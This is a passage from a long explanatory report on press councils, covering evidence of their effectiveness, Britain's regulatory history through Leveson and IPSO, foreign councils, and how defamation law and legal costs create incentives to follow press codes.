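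Most councils' information on compliance is patchy, too. In answers to a survey published by AIPCE, the Finnish council said that publications never protest against a reprimand by refusing to print it. The Dutch council cannot force publications to print its decisions, but said that most do so faithfully. It wanted more of them to do so, as did Serbia's council. In Canada, a member that had strongly objected to the council's process became more willing to respond to complaints and post decisions.

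Councils at least agree on what a correction should look like. Researchers at Ghent University examined 178 decisions that nine European councils made in 2022 and interviewed the councils. AIPCE's *European media councils face common challenges in the digital age* reports that all nine insisted on prompt, explicit corrections but still had difficulties with social media.

### What journalists say about press councils

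A council that only settled individual disputes would be of limited use. To improve journalism more widely, it has to influence reporters and editors who have never faced a complaint.

The largest study of that influence is MediaAcT, an EU-funded project that surveyed 1,762 journalists online in twelve European countries, Jordan and Tunisia. The fieldwork took place in 2011 and 2012, according to the European Journalism Observatory. Journalists rated how much "media accountability instruments" affected professional standards. These included press councils, ethics codes, media law, ombudsmen, newsroom blogs and criticism on social media.

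MediaAcT's *Final Report Summary* reports that journalists in almost every country in the study thought media law and their own newsroom's ethical guidelines had the most influence, and rated press councils and press codes considerably lower. The researchers suggest that journalists take an instrument more seriously if it could affect their own careers. An editor can discipline or dismiss a reporter, whereas a press council usually criticises the publication.

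Journalists did not want the state to regulate the press instead, and most agreed that formal systems of media regulation were open to political abuse. But they were also dissatisfied with the existing system, and British journalists agreed most strongly that self-regulation needed more sanctions to be effective. When an EU expert group proposed stronger sanctions for press councils, industry representatives replied that the existing systems worked well, and many of those in Britain opposed any form of co-regulation.

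Journalists in Finland and Switzerland thought highly of their press councils and supported almost all the other instruments more than journalists elsewhere did. The researchers offer several possible reasons. Both countries have few journalists, about 8,000 in Finland and 9,000 in Switzerland, compared with 50,000 to 70,000 in countries such as Germany and Britain. Public criticism may be more embarrassing in a small profession because colleagues know one another. Journalists in both countries also criticise each other more often, and their news industries were relatively wealthy. The survey cannot separate these explanations, so a country that copied the Finnish council would not necessarily get the same results.

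The survey has other limitations. Only seven of the 14 countries had a press council of the usual self-regulatory kind, so many journalists in the other seven were rating something they had little or no experience of. The survey also predates IPSO, which began work in 2014. Above all, it measured what journalists believed. The project's journal article, *How effective is media self-regulation?* (Lönnendonker, Zambrano and colleagues, 2015), likewise describes how journalists perceive the effects of these instruments rather than observing how they work.

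The survey may also have underestimated the councils by treating them as separate from newsroom guidelines. In Denmark, which was not one of the 14 countries, the council says that news organisations base their own guidelines on the national ethics code. Norway's council says that newsrooms use its decisions in internal training. A reporter who learns a rule from an editor may not know that it came from the press council.

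Some journalists do not know that their national press council exists. In a 2020 survey of 454 journalists in nine European countries, 68% knew of their council, according to AIPCE. Some of the countries had few respondents. Journalists who answer a survey about press councils are probably more interested in them than most, so the true figure could well be lower.

### What councils say about themselves

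Raymond Harder, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, made the broadest comparison of the councils themselves. He interviewed representatives of 28 councils about their funding, independence, remit and procedures, and asked how anyone could tell that the councils had an effect. AIPCE's *New dataset and report on the state of media councils* describes the method. The Flemish council supervised the study, part of an EU-funded project run by journalists' organisations, press councils and universities, according to AIPCE's *Media Councils publish the first ever review of journalistic self-regulation in Europe*.

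The study is useful for comparing rules and budgets, but less useful for judging results, because the councils were describing their own work. In the database that followed, 36 councils answered a question about their impact. Several treated a rise in complaints as a sign of success. The German council said it showed that the public accepted self-regulation, and the Catalan council said it showed trust. Slovenia's council took its steady number of complaints as a sign of respect. Iceland's said that it was upholding fewer complaints than before, which suggested that journalists were learning. Each interpretation is plausible, but these numbers are a weak test of a council's impact if a rise, a fall or no change can all be read as success.

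Some councils gave more specific answers. The Flemish council said that journalists now followed the rules on privacy and the right of reply more closely. The Estonian council said that one local newspaper had improved its reporting after joining the system. French-speaking Belgium's council said that journalists often asked it for advice before publishing a story. Such advice might prevent breaches, but it would not appear in the complaint statistics.

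Koene found similar support among her 144 experts and stakeholders, who broadly agreed that press councils were a valuable form of self-regulation. Some thought the councils reduced the number of court cases, but many criticised them for doing too little on their own initiative. Koene says that hers is not a scientific study. It is a good guide to what people who know the councils well think of them, but many of those people have a stake in the system.

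### Evidence from decisions and from behaviour

Researchers at Ghent University avoided the problem of self-assessment by studying councils' decisions. Their first study covered 333 decisions by nine councils, chosen to represent different media systems and levels of experience. AIPCE's *Complaints to European media councils are mostly about lack of truth* reports that complaints were most often about accuracy (30%), followed by privacy and human dignity. About 84% of complaints concerned how journalists had prepared a story, for example by gathering information unfairly or breaking an agreement with a source.

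The second study, of the 178 decisions, found that the councils applied most principles similarly. They differed most on discrimination and hate speech. The Irish council, for instance, considers only a fixed list of characteristics, while others interpret the rule more broadly. Consistency matters because journalists can learn from rulings only if they can predict how a council will apply the code. But neither study followed journalists after a decision to see whether they changed their habits.

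Researchers at the University of Sheffield came closer to measuring change in 2018, when they found that publishers regulated by IPSO had become better at handling complaints and correcting inaccuracies. IPSO commissioned the research, but the bigger problem is that the improvement described in IPSO's summary concerns only its own members. Other publishers may have improved just as much over the same years, perhaps because readers could now point out mistakes on social media.

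Some of IPSO's best evidence that it works comes from its privacy notices, which have little to do with complaints. People who do not want journalists to contact them can ask IPSO to send publishers a notice. The notice is a warning and does not ban publishers from covering the story. IPSO issued 538 notices in its first ten years. In 2024 it issued 54 and upheld no complaints about a newspaper contacting someone after a notice had gone out.

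IPSO's notices probably keep some reporters away. A lack of upheld complaints usually proves little, because people may not notice a breach or know where to complain, but the people these notices protect would notice a reporter on the doorstep and have already dealt with IPSO. Each notice is a simple request that an editor can pass on in a minute, so the notices' success does not mean that IPSO can make newspapers check their facts more carefully.

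In 2025, IPSO upheld a complaint from the family of John Chapman, a British aid worker killed in Gaza. A reporter from The Sun had gone to his parents' home for a comment and told them about the fatal airstrike, then stayed when they were likely to receive distressing news. Nothing IPSO could order afterwards would change how they had found out. In a case like this, a press council does much more good if it changes what reporters do beforehand.

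None of these studies compares the same newsrooms' conduct before and after an adverse ruling, or the conduct of members and non-members. Britain would suit the second comparison because the Guardian, the Financial Times, The Independent and the Evening Standard are outside IPSO. Researchers could check a random sample of articles from both groups against the same code, much as Serbia's council does with its newspapers. They would have to allow for other differences, since the Financial Times and The Sun would publish different kinds of stories even if neither had a regulator. Following the same newspapers before and after they joined or left a council would be more convincing.

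### Do press councils make people trust the news?

Supporters often say that press councils increase public trust, because readers will have more confidence in a newspaper if someone independent can hold it to account. France set up its council in 2019 partly in response to a loss of trust in the media.

Readers have to know that a press council exists before it can reassure them. Almost all of Koene's respondents named the lack of public awareness as one of the biggest problems. Some people confuse press councils with journalists' associations, or with the departments that handle late newspapers and subscriptions. A council that people haven't heard of can still raise trust indirectly by making journalism better.

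The councils themselves offer little evidence of their effect on trust. Québec's council has existed for about 50 years and notes that 80% of people there trust the media, far more than in the surrounding region. Finland's council says that it enjoys strong public trust. Neither shows whether the trust or the council came first. A successful press council may be easier to run in a country where people already trust institutions.

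Journalists disagree about whether admitting mistakes increases trust. In the MediaAcT survey, many journalists in Spain, Italy, Poland and Romania thought that publishing corrections, or explaining online how their newsrooms worked, would damage trust. They may be right in the short term, because a correction tells readers about an error that most of them had missed. It could still increase trust later, if readers come to expect a newspaper to admit its mistakes. The survey covered journalists, not readers, so it doesn't show which effect is stronger.

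## Why do publishers stay in some press councils and leave others?

A press council has no authority over a newspaper that does not belong to it. Membership is voluntary in most countries, so a publisher that dislikes a ruling can leave, pay less or threaten to do either. Britain's long record shows why publishers join and what happens when one leaves. Its main publishers have set up four voluntary bodies since 1953, and public inquiries have examined the press seven times since 1947.

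### Britain from 1949 to 1995

In 1949, a Royal Commission recommended that the press industry set up a General Council of the Press, with about a fifth of the seats for outsiders. The government had no plans to make this compulsory. *'Moving in concentric circles'?*, a study of cabinet papers and other records by Harker, Street and Cross, found that Herbert Morrison, the deputy prime minister, had told colleagues before the inquiry began that he did not expect it to lead to legislation.

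The proprietors opposed the idea, and for more than three years nothing happened. Then the MP C. J. Simmons introduced a bill to create a statutory council. He withdrew it with a warning to the industry, according to a campaigners' press release in Press Gazette's *From the Royal Commission to Leveson* (2012). The proprietors founded the General Council in 1953, but O'Malley's *Seventy years and counting* notes that they gave no seats to outsiders.

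Outsiders joined the council only after the next threat of legislation. In 1962, a second Royal Commission advised the government to set the industry a deadline and to legislate if the industry missed it. The following year, the General Council became the Press Council, with a retired judge as its chair and a fifth of its seats for members of the public.

In 1977, a third Royal Commission called for a written code of conduct, but the Press Council refused to write one. Ministers were more worried about newspapers closing and showed little interest in the commission's findings on regulation.

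During the 1980s, the tabloids became more aggressive and the Press Council could not restrain them. *When Does Press Self-Regulation Work?* (Finkelstein and Tiffen, 2015) reports that The Sun accounted for about 40% of the complaints upheld in 1987. After one ruling against it, the newspaper printed the verdict, repeated the original allegations and mocked the complainant for "scuttling to the Press Council".

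By 1989, bills on privacy and the right of reply had enough support among MPs to force the government to act. A Home Office minister, David Mellor, warned the press that it was drinking in the last chance saloon. The government asked a committee under David Calcutt, a barrister, to investigate. In 1990, the committee recommended a new Press Complaints Commission (PCC) and gave the industry a final chance to show that self-regulation could work. It also designed, in detail, the statutory tribunal that would take over if the PCC failed. The industry opened the PCC in 1991, this time with a written code.

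Calcutt reviewed the PCC in 1993, decided that it had failed, and recommended the tribunal and a new privacy law. But the government now had a tiny majority, and newspapers that normally supported it were attacking the prime minister. The tribunal was also easy to portray as draconian, Bingham (2012) argues, and even prominent critics of the press rejected it. The industry offered concessions, including extra funding and a telephone hotline, and in 1995 the government ruled out statutory regulation.

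The government also dropped the privacy law, partly for tactical reasons. Stephen Dorrell, the minister responsible, later said that passing the law would have used up the government's last believable threat. Ministers could then have pressed for further reforms only by threatening statutory regulation, which nobody expected any more.

The industry therefore made its largest changes in 1953, 1963 and 1991, when legislation looked possible, and did little after 1949 and 1977, when it did not. Lord Justice Leveson, the judge who led the next inquiry, described this history as moving in "concentric circles". Harker and colleagues think that is too simple, because the early inquiries were mostly about who owned newspapers and why so many were closing. The inquiries' failure to improve journalists' behaviour is therefore weak evidence against self-regulation. Outside members and a written code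 outlasted the threats of legislation that produced them, but the industry seldom went further without a new threat.

### What the Leveson Inquiry found

The PCC looked into phone hacking at the News of the World in 2007 and 2009, and both times appeared to clear the newspaper of serious misconduct. In its 2009 report, the PCC also criticised the Guardian, which had been investigating the story. In July 2011, the Guardian revealed that the News of the World had hacked the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl, and the government appointed Leveson to investigate the press.

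In November 2012, the Leveson Inquiry's *The Press Complaints Commission and its Effectiveness* credited the PCC's staff with hard work and useful mediation, but concluded that the PCC was a complaints service and had never been a regulator.

Money was part of the PCC's trouble. Publishers funded it through the Press Board of Finance, which said it had never refused a request for more. Leveson thought this missed the point, since the PCC knew who funded it and how hard it would be to ask. In 2010, the PCC's own director reviewed its finances and called it "considerably underfunded". Its work had grown over five years, while its income had not risen in real terms.

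The Press Board also appointed the PCC's chair, serving editors sat on the PCC, and a committee of editors wrote the code. An industry can fund a regulator without controlling it this much. The advertising industry pays for Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, but Peta Buscombe, who chaired the PCC from 2009 to 2011, said that the authority's funding body was much less involved in spending decisions than the Press Board.

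The PCC also could not find out what had happened inside a newspaper. It could not demand documents or sworn evidence, or punish anyone who misled it. It usually investigated by exchanging letters with the newspaper's lawyers or managing editor. This was a poor way to uncover phone hacking, because the people answering the letters had strong reasons to hide it.

Finally, publishers could leave. In January 2011, Richard Desmond's company, Northern & Shell, refused to pay its contribution, and the PCC could no longer deal with complaints about the Express and Star newspapers. Desmond told the inquiry that he had lost confidence in the PCC's independence. The company's witnesses also mentioned an older grievance, that the PCC's chairman had publicly criticised the editor of the Daily Express over its coverage of the disappearance of Madeleine McCann, a British child. The newspapers said they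 still followed the code, but the PCC could no longer check this for their readers. According to Finkelstein and Tiffen, Desmond's companies did not seem to suffer for leaving.

The freedom to leave also affected the publishers that stayed. Buscombe said three editors had threatened to quit over rulings against them, although the editors questioned her account. Leveson thought the details mattered less than the fact that such a threat was credible. Anyone who knew this could reasonably suspect the PCC of going easy on newspapers to keep them as members. Lord Black, the chairman of the Press Board, called incomplete membership "part of the price we pay" for a voluntary system, but Leveson thought it was too great a drawback.

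The Leveson Inquiry's *Conclusions and Recommendations for Future Regulation of the Press* said that no new system would be effective unless it covered all significant news publishers. Almost every witness agreed, including owners and editors. Paul Dacre, editor of the Daily Mail, at first asked Parliament to find a way of compelling newspapers to take part but later changed his mind. Few of the others who opposed legislation could explain how else to keep a publisher like Desmond in the system.

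Leveson proposed keeping membership voluntary but making it expensive to stay out. The industry would set up its own regulator, a separate statutory body would check that the regulator was independent and effective, and members would have advantages in court. Tambini (2012), in *Leveson Report*, called this answer to the "Desmond Problem" the report's most radical proposal.

### After Leveson

The prime minister, David Cameron, rejected a statute on the day the report appeared. In March 2013, the main parties agreed to set up the checking body by royal charter instead, and it became the Press Recognition Panel. Most publishers refused to deal with the panel and founded IPSO.

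In *IPSO*, Ramsay and Barnett (2021) traced the new body's rules to a plan the industry submitted to Leveson in July 2012. Leveson welcomed parts of the plan but rejected it as a whole, mainly because it left the industry too much control. Ramsay and Barnett divided the plan into 84 components and found three-quarters of them in IPSO's governing documents. They also found that the draft rules of July 2013 allowed a standards investigation into failures that were "serious or systemic", but by October "or" had become "and", which created the high threshold that Hacked Off objects to. Ramsay and Barnett are severe critics of IPSO, but anyone can check this finding by comparing the documents.

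The publishers that remain outside IPSO, including those of the Guardian and the Financial Times, broke away from the rest of the industry during the negotiations. The major publishers have also stayed out of Impress because they see recognition by the Panel as a step towards state control, according to Oxford University Press' *Fragmentation of press regulation*. The legal costs rule meant to change their minds never came into force, and the pressure that had led the industry to reform itself eased, as it had before.

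IPSO partly addresses the problem of publishers leaving, as Desmond did, by having them sign a contract. The industry had proposed five-year contracts, and Leveson objected that nothing guaranteed the system would survive beyond the first term. IPSO has now lasted twelve years, and it regulates the Express titles.

### Australia and the United States

Australia's publishers also acted when they felt threatened. In 1975, the minister for the media, Moss Cass, said a voluntary press council would be desirable. An editorial in The Australian compared the idea to Nazi Germany, but within two months the publishers had begun to set up their own council, the Australian Press Council, which opened in 1976.

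Three years later, the council criticised an Adelaide newspaper, The News, for its coverage of a state election. Its owner, News Limited, withdrew from the council and stayed out until 1987, when it took over another large newspaper group. News Limited later put pressure on the council without leaving. It cut its funding by $100,000 because it disapproved of a research project the council had begun on the state of Australia's newspapers. By 2021, its successor, News Corp Australia, was paying more than half of the council's budget, according to Wilding and Molitorisz in *Improving News Media Oversight*. The council can therefore hardly afford for its largest member to leave.

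In 2012, a government inquiry led by Ray Finkelstein, a former federal judge, proposed ending this dependence. Publishers could no longer opt out, the government would fund the council at twice its existing level, and newspapers would have to print rulings according to an agreed formula. The standards would stay the same, there would be no fines, and half the members would still come from the industry.

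Publishers reacted to the proposals as if the government were about to censor them. Bob Cronin, editor-in-chief of West Australian Newspapers, likened the proposals to life under Stalin. Several newspaper owners had once dismissed the Press Council as useless (Rupert Murdoch called the British version a "fig-leaf" in 1972), but by the time of the inquiry they were all defending it. The proposals never became law. West Australian Newspapers left the council soon after the report and set up its own complaints body.

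In the United States, the National News Council opened in 1973 to promote accuracy and fairness, and closed in 1984 after the major news organisations failed to support it. Wilding and Molitorisz note that the First Amendment, which protects the press from government restrictions, has made Americans suspicious of any oversight of the news. The council was private, so it did not violate the First Amendment. American publishers, unlike British ones, had little reason to fear that a statutory regulator would replace it, so they could let it close at little risk.

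### Sweden, Germany and Finland

The councils in Sweden, Germany and Finland have kept most of the mainstream press as voluntary members. People have attributed this to joint ownership by publishers and journalists, public money, favourable laws and a more responsible press. *Reforming the PCC* (Puppis, Broughton Micova and Tambini, 2012) compares councils across Europe, and its findings allow a rough test of these explanations.

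| Council, as of 2012 | Journalists among the founders | Some tax funding | Compulsory by law | Can impose a fine or fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Finland | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Britain (PCC) | No | No | No | No |

A press council doesn't need public funding, since Sweden managed without it. Public funding may still protect a council's independence, because a publisher that pays only part of the budget does less damage by leaving. Governments can contribute money without otherwise getting involved, as they do in Finland and Germany.

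Compulsion keeps publishers in press councils, though it isn't essential either. In Denmark, the law created the press council and made membership mandatory for some news organisations, so they cannot leave as Desmond did. Legal rewards for members may also encourage publishers to stay.

Sweden's example suggests that publishers will accept a financial penalty, at least a small one. This weakens the argument that a voluntary council must avoid fines to keep its members.

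The three successful councils differ from the PCC only in the first column. Puppis and colleagues think that a council founded by both journalists and owners has wider legitimacy. It could also be harder to leave, since a proprietor who left would be breaking an agreement with the newspaper's own journalists. But four councils are too few to settle the question, and Australia is a counterexample. Its journalists' union belonged to the Press Council, and West Australian Newspapers still left. In 2021, the union announced that it was quitting too, because it considered the council no longer fit for purpose.

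Professional culture is the hardest explanation to test. Ola Sigvardsson, then Sweden's press ombudsman, said that Swedish publishers had "a desire to behave decently". That may be true, but the main evidence for this desire is the cooperation it is supposed to explain. The MediaAcT researchers' point about small professions may help explain Finland, but not Germany, which has roughly as many journalists as Britain.

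Competition may matter more than national character. O'Malley traces the British press's sensationalism and intrusion to the circulation wars of the 1920s and 1930s, and attributes the scandals of the 1980s to the same pressure. A newspaper that expects to lose readers by behaving well has a reason to resist an effective council, whatever its journalists believe.

### When does self-regulation work?

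In 2000, the Australian government's Taskforce on Industry Self-Regulation reported on when an industry can be left to regulate itself. It was interested in consumer markets generally, not the press. Finkelstein and Tiffen give the conditions it adopted:

- There is no strong public interest concern.
- The risk is low, meaning that little harm would follow if self-regulation failed.
- The market can fix the problem, because firms have a reason to write rules and keep to them, such as winning customers.

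Finkelstein and Tiffen add that self-regulation can work when firms share an interest in protecting themselves from rogues. Their example is Australia's market researchers, who depend on the public's willingness to answer questions. If salespeople pose as researchers, people stop answering, and every honest firm suffers. The researchers' association policed its members well enough that the government exempted market research when it created a register of people who did not want telemarketing calls.

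They argue that the press is in a very different position. The public interest is strong because newspapers influence politics, and the harm they do can ruin people's lives. A few companies own most of the newspapers, so one departure can severely weaken a council. Editors broadly agree on what the codes should say but not on how to apply them. Above all, the market tends to reward bad behaviour.

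They illustrate the last point with a story from the memoirs of Piers Morgan, a former editor of the News of the World. The Mail on Sunday had an exclusive interview with the rugby player Will Carling and warned Morgan not to breach its copyright. Morgan estimated the damages at £50,000 at most and decided the story was worth it. If editors will break the law when the damages are low enough, a critical ruling from a press council is unlikely to deter them much.

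Finkelstein is defending proposals that he wrote himself, and his argument would also apply to Sweden and Finland, where newspapers influence politics and can harm people, yet publishers have supported their councils for decades. The first two conditions are for judging when it would be safe to rely on self-regulation, not whether publishers will cooperate. To predict cooperation, it is more useful to ask whether firms gain by following the rules and whether they suffer from one another's misconduct. A hacking scandal at one newspaper can damage trust in all of them, although the offender keeps the readers in the meantime.

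AI developers would fail the low-risk condition even more clearly than newspapers, because their safety policies are meant to prevent severe harm. They may have more reason to restrain one another, since an accident at one company could lead to strict regulation of all of them. But they compete fiercely, and a developer that skips a slow safety test can release its model sooner.

### The case for voluntary councils

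By 2012, even the publishers did not want to keep the PCC as it was. They defended a voluntary system largely by pointing to the dangers of the alternative. Leveson's recognition body would have had no power over individual stories, but critics feared that a later government could change its remit and make it demand stricter rules from the regulator. Michael Gove, then a cabinet minister and a former journalist, told the inquiry that regulation might restrict freedom without achieving its aims. He was also one of the few witnesses who did not mind if some newspapers stayed outside any system.

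O'Malley replies that the state already limits what British newspapers may print, through laws on official secrets and contempt of court, and that it regulates broadcasters without censoring them. These examples show that a free press can survive some regulation, but they don't guarantee that every future government would use a new power with restraint, which was the publishers' worry.

Defenders can also point to the help a cooperative council can give. Gerry McCann, Madeleine's father, told Leveson that photographers had constantly taken pictures of his two younger children but quickly stopped once he contacted the PCC. Buscombe said that because the PCC had close relations with editors, it sometimes needed only minutes to prevent a story or picture from appearing. Editors might be less helpful to a regulator that their newspapers had been forced to join.

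The McCanns' experience also shows the limits of cooperation. Newspapers published highly defamatory articles about the family, and the PCC's chairman advised Gerry McCann to go to court. The PCC could have opened its own investigation but never did, which Leveson found inexplicable. Editors were willing to call off photographers when asked, but they were less likely to welcome an inquiry into their own front pages.

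Compulsory membership also raises a practical problem, because the law would have to define who must join. Coe (2023), in *Press regulation in the United Kingdom in a changed media ecosystem*, thinks that a mandatory scheme might work for established newspapers but would not suit the many individuals who now publish news online, even though they can do the same kinds of harm. Coe regards the current British system as unsatisfactory even for newspapers, but would rather overhaul voluntary regulation than abandon it. The legal scholar Paul Wragg argues instead that newspapers should be required to join.

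## How does editors' legal liability support voluntary codes?

Newspapers that refuse to join a press council must still obey defamation law. An editor may check a story twice because of the code, the risk of a lawsuit or both, so it is hard to tell how much of that care is due to the code. Some countries have deliberately linked press codes to defamation law, which makes the law's contribution easier to see.

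### What a defamation claimant must prove

In English and Irish defamation law, the claimant must show that the statement would damage their reputation among reasonable people, that readers would take it to be about them, and that the defendant published it to at least one other person. The claimant does not have to prove that the statement was false. A newspaper that defends a story as true must prove that it is, so it has good reason to keep notes and to have a lawyer read risky stories before publication.

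Claimants in England and Wales must also show that a statement published since 1 January 2014 caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. Ireland has adopted a similar test, but only for companies, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in its briefing *A landmark moment for press freedom in Ireland* (2026). Individuals there do not have to show serious harm. A senator told the Irish parliament that the country, with 5.3 million people, had as many defamation cases as the whole UK, with 68 million, according to The Irish Times' *Proposed defamation law reforms fall short of addressing free speech concerns* (2025). If that is right, Ireland has about 13 times as many cases per person as the UK.

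Defamation claimants can usually sue the writer, the editor and the company that owns the publication. Ireland's *Defamation Act 2009* (2009), in the Law Reform Commission's updated text, gives printers, distributors and the operators of electronic systems a defence if they took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect a problem. Authors, editors and publishers cannot use it. People have begun to sue AI companies over false statements by chatbots, so courts must decide which of these categories a developer fits.

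A publisher has four main defences:

- The statement was true in all material respects.
- It was privileged, for example because it was a fair and accurate report of a court case.
- It was an honestly held opinion on a matter of public interest, with a proper basis in fact.
- It was on a matter of public interest and the publisher acted responsibly, even if it cannot prove that the statement was true.

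Some of these tests resemble the rules in newsroom codes. IPSO rejected Faye Hogan's complaint because the Telegraph & Argus had reported the inquest accurately, and a court would have applied much the same test.

The law also encourages the quick corrections that codes call for. An Irish publisher can offer to correct a disputed statement, apologise and pay compensation, and if the claimant refuses, the offer can serve as a defence. A court considers an apology when setting damages but cannot treat it as an admission of liability. Without that protection, a lawyer might well tell an editor who had broken the code to say nothing.

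For new claims since March 2026, a correction under such an offer must also be about as prominent as the original statement, unless the claimant asks for something else. This rule is stricter than IPSO, which accepted a page 2 correction of the Telegraph's front-page headline.

### The responsible editor

When a claimant sues a large company, the person who decided to run the story may not suffer much. Sweden's Freedom of the Press Act, which is part of the constitution, deals with this by making one named person answerable for everything in a periodical. The owner appoints this responsible editor, who must have the power to stop anything from going to print. If an article is defamatory, the responsible editor answers for it in court, even without having read it, and the reporter does not. The owner may also have to pay damages. The rule protects reporters and their sources, and nobody has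 to work out who in the newsroom was to blame.

Denmark goes further and writes press ethics into law. CMT's *Denmark* (2024), a guide from the Centre for Media Transition at the University of Technology Sydney, explains that the Media Liability Act requires editors, journalists and owners to follow "sound press ethics". The press council decides what that means in each case, using 23 advisory rules. Some duties under the Act apply only to editors. If an outlet refuses to publish a council ruling, its responsible editor risks a fine or up to four months in prison.

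Jens Erik Olsen, the editor of a local weekly, tested this in 1997 by refusing to print a ruling. The council reported him to the police, and a court fined him 3,000 kroner and ordered him to publish. He appealed, and the High Court raised the fine to 5,000 kroner, a few hundred pounds at the time. The council does not seem to have used the power since the 1990s, according to CMT, whose researchers interviewed its chairman in 2022.

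Denmark's threat of prison may be so effective that it never needs to be carried out. But Finland's council has no such threat behind it, and it says its publications never refuse to print a reprimand either. The Danish penalty also did little to stop editors from printing rulings where few people would read them. Fielden's *Regulating the Press* reported in 2012 that a Danish parliamentary committee had accused newspapers of doing this.

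Danish law also gives media that come under the council the right to protect their sources and to see court files that are closed to the public. Some online publications can choose whether to join, and more than 350 websites, blogs and social media accounts had registered by 2012. Fielden attributes this to the credibility of membership and the chance to settle complaints more cheaply than in court. The legal rights may have helped too, but nobody seems to have asked the new members which of these mattered most.

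### Ireland's bargain with the press

Ireland's newspapers spent years asking for a milder defamation law, while some politicians wanted more oversight of the press. According to *Maintaining Freedom with Responsibility*, a conference paper on the Irish council's website, after Michael McDowell became justice minister in 2002, the newspapers agreed to accept a press council in return for reform of the law. The industry set up the council in 2007, before parliament passed the reform, as a sign of good faith.

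British publishers had to decide whether to take part, because about a quarter of the daily newspapers sold in Ireland were Irish editions of British titles. They disliked having a statute mention a press council, but their objections faded when it became clear that the government would have no say in the council's funding, membership or policy. Although several of the same companies later refused to accept a recognition system in Britain, the Irish case means they evidently did not oppose every form of statutory recognition.

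The main reward for publishers was in section 26 of Ireland's Defamation Act 2009, which let a publisher defend a statement it could not prove by showing that publication was fair and reasonable and part of a discussion of public interest. The original text, in the Irish Statute Book's *Defamation Act 2009* (2009), listed ten matters for a court to consider. These included how far a member of the Press Council had followed its code and obeyed its rulings, and how far a non-member had followed equivalent standards. A newspaper could therefore get similar credit in court without joining, so the section encouraged following a code more than joining the council.

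Even so, Fielden thinks the incentive was strong enough to persuade Richard Desmond. His British newspapers left the PCC, but the Irish Daily Star, which he co-owned, stayed in the Irish council. This is only one newspaper, though, and Desmond's partner may have had as much say in the decision. Nearly all the other Irish newspapers had also joined, so leaving would have attracted more attention than it did in Britain.

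This reward no longer exists for new cases. Ireland's president signed the *Defamation (Amendment) Act 2026* into law on 19 February 2026, and most of it took effect on 1 March. The test in the new section 26 is whether the statement was on a matter of public interest, and whether the publisher reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest and acted in good faith. The court must consider whether the publisher made reasonable checks, but the section does not mention the Press Council or its code.

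McDowell, by then an independent senator, was behind a late amendment that also requires publication to have been "fair in all of the circumstances", according to The Irish Times' *Defamation Bill returns to Dáil after being passed in Seanad* (2026).

A newspaper can presumably still cite the code as evidence that its checks were reasonable, but the court no longer has an explicit instruction to consider it. The old section still applies to statements published before March 2026, but it will soon matter very little because claimants have one year to sue, or at most two with the court's permission.

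The Press Council had wanted the opposite, asking for courts to reduce damages against members with a good record of following the code and to consider whether the claimant had gone to the council first. Eoin O'Dell, an Irish legal scholar, also proposed on Inforrm (2024) protecting members from punitive damages and letting judges consider a publisher's adherence to the code when deciding who should pay the legal costs. Parliament adopted none of these proposals.

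Instead, the 2026 Act tries to steer claimants toward the Press Council. Before starting a case, a solicitor must tell the client about the council's complaints procedure, where it applies, and file a sworn declaration confirming this. Without the declaration, the court must adjourn the case. The time limit for suing also stops running while the council considers a complaint, so people no longer lose their chance to sue by complaining first. Another rule would let judges penalise a party that unreasonably refuses to try the council, but it was not yet in force in the Law Reform Commission's text.

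These rules still give publishers some reason to belong to the council, since only members can offer its complaints procedure as an alternative to a lawsuit. This incentive is weaker than before, because complainants need not use the council and can still sue if they are unhappy with the outcome.

Irish law also protects the council itself by giving qualified privilege to its rulings and to a newspaper's publication of a ruling against itself. This protection matters because rulings can damage publishers' reputations, and publishers sometimes object. The German press council reprimanded the magazine Eco-Test for overstating the link between babies' eczema creams and cancer. As Fielden recounts, the magazine took the council to court instead of printing the reprimand, arguing that the council had damaged its reputation.

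### Codes and costs in British law

British statutes refer to codes in several places, regardless of whether a publisher belongs to a press council. The public-interest defence in the Defamation Act 2013 doesn't name any code, but it requires a publisher to show that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. A newspaper that sought the other side's comments and checked its sources, as a good code requires, will find this easier to prove.

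The Human Rights Act 1998 is more explicit, requiring courts to take account of "any relevant privacy code" when they consider whether to restrict journalism. The Data Protection Act 2018 exempts journalists from many of its rules if they reasonably believe that publication is in the public interest. When deciding whether it is, they must take into account the relevant code from a list that contains the Editors' Code and the codes of the BBC and Ofcom. The list in the 2018 Act left out the code of Impress, the only press council with official recognition, so a publisher could benefit from an industry code while rejecting the recognition system.

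Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 was meant to give publishers a much stronger reason to join a recognised regulator, following Leveson's idea of using legal costs as an incentive. In England, the losing side normally pays most of the winner's costs. Under section 40, a publisher that belonged to a recognised regulator would not usually have had to pay the claimant's costs even if it lost, while one that could have joined but had not would usually have had to pay them even if it won.

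Suppose each side spends £100,000 on lawyers, and the publisher has an 80% chance of winning. Leaving damages aside, and assuming that the winner normally recovers all its costs, the publisher would pay:

| Costs rule | If it wins | If it loses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | £0 | £200,000 | £40,000 |
| Section 40, member | £0 | £100,000 | £20,000 |
| Section 40, non-member | £200,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 |

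With these figures, a non-member would have paid on average ten times as much as a member. Judges could have made exceptions where the result was unjust, or where the regulator's arbitration scheme could not have settled the dispute. But few publishers could have ignored a difference of that size. Publishers also had a reasonable complaint, because a non-member could have published a true story, won in court and still had to pay both sides' legal costs.

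No government brought section 40 into force, and section 50 of the Media Act 2024 repealed it, as Inforrm confirms. Nobody therefore knows whether the main newspapers would have joined Impress to avoid the costs, set up another regulator that the Press Recognition Panel could approve, or paid the costs.

The same Act protects members of an approved regulator from exemplary damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. But IPSO is not an approved regulator, so the protection does not help most large newspapers.

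### When does a breach pay?

All these laws try to change a calculation that can be written as an inequality. A publisher has a financial reason to avoid a breach if

p × (R + C + L) > G

Here p is the chance of being caught and R is the damage to the publisher's reputation. C is the cost of putting things right, such as giving up space for a correction. L is the legal cost, and G is what the publisher gains from the breach.

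Piers Morgan's willingness to risk £50,000 in damages for the Mail on Sunday's interview with Will Carling gives a rough idea of the numbers. The case concerned copyright rather than defamation, but the reasoning is the same. He was certain to be caught, since the Mail on Sunday had already warned him and could read his front page, so p was 1. He gave no weight to his newspaper's reputation or to the cost of a correction, so R and C were zero:

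1 × (0 + 0 + £50,000) < G

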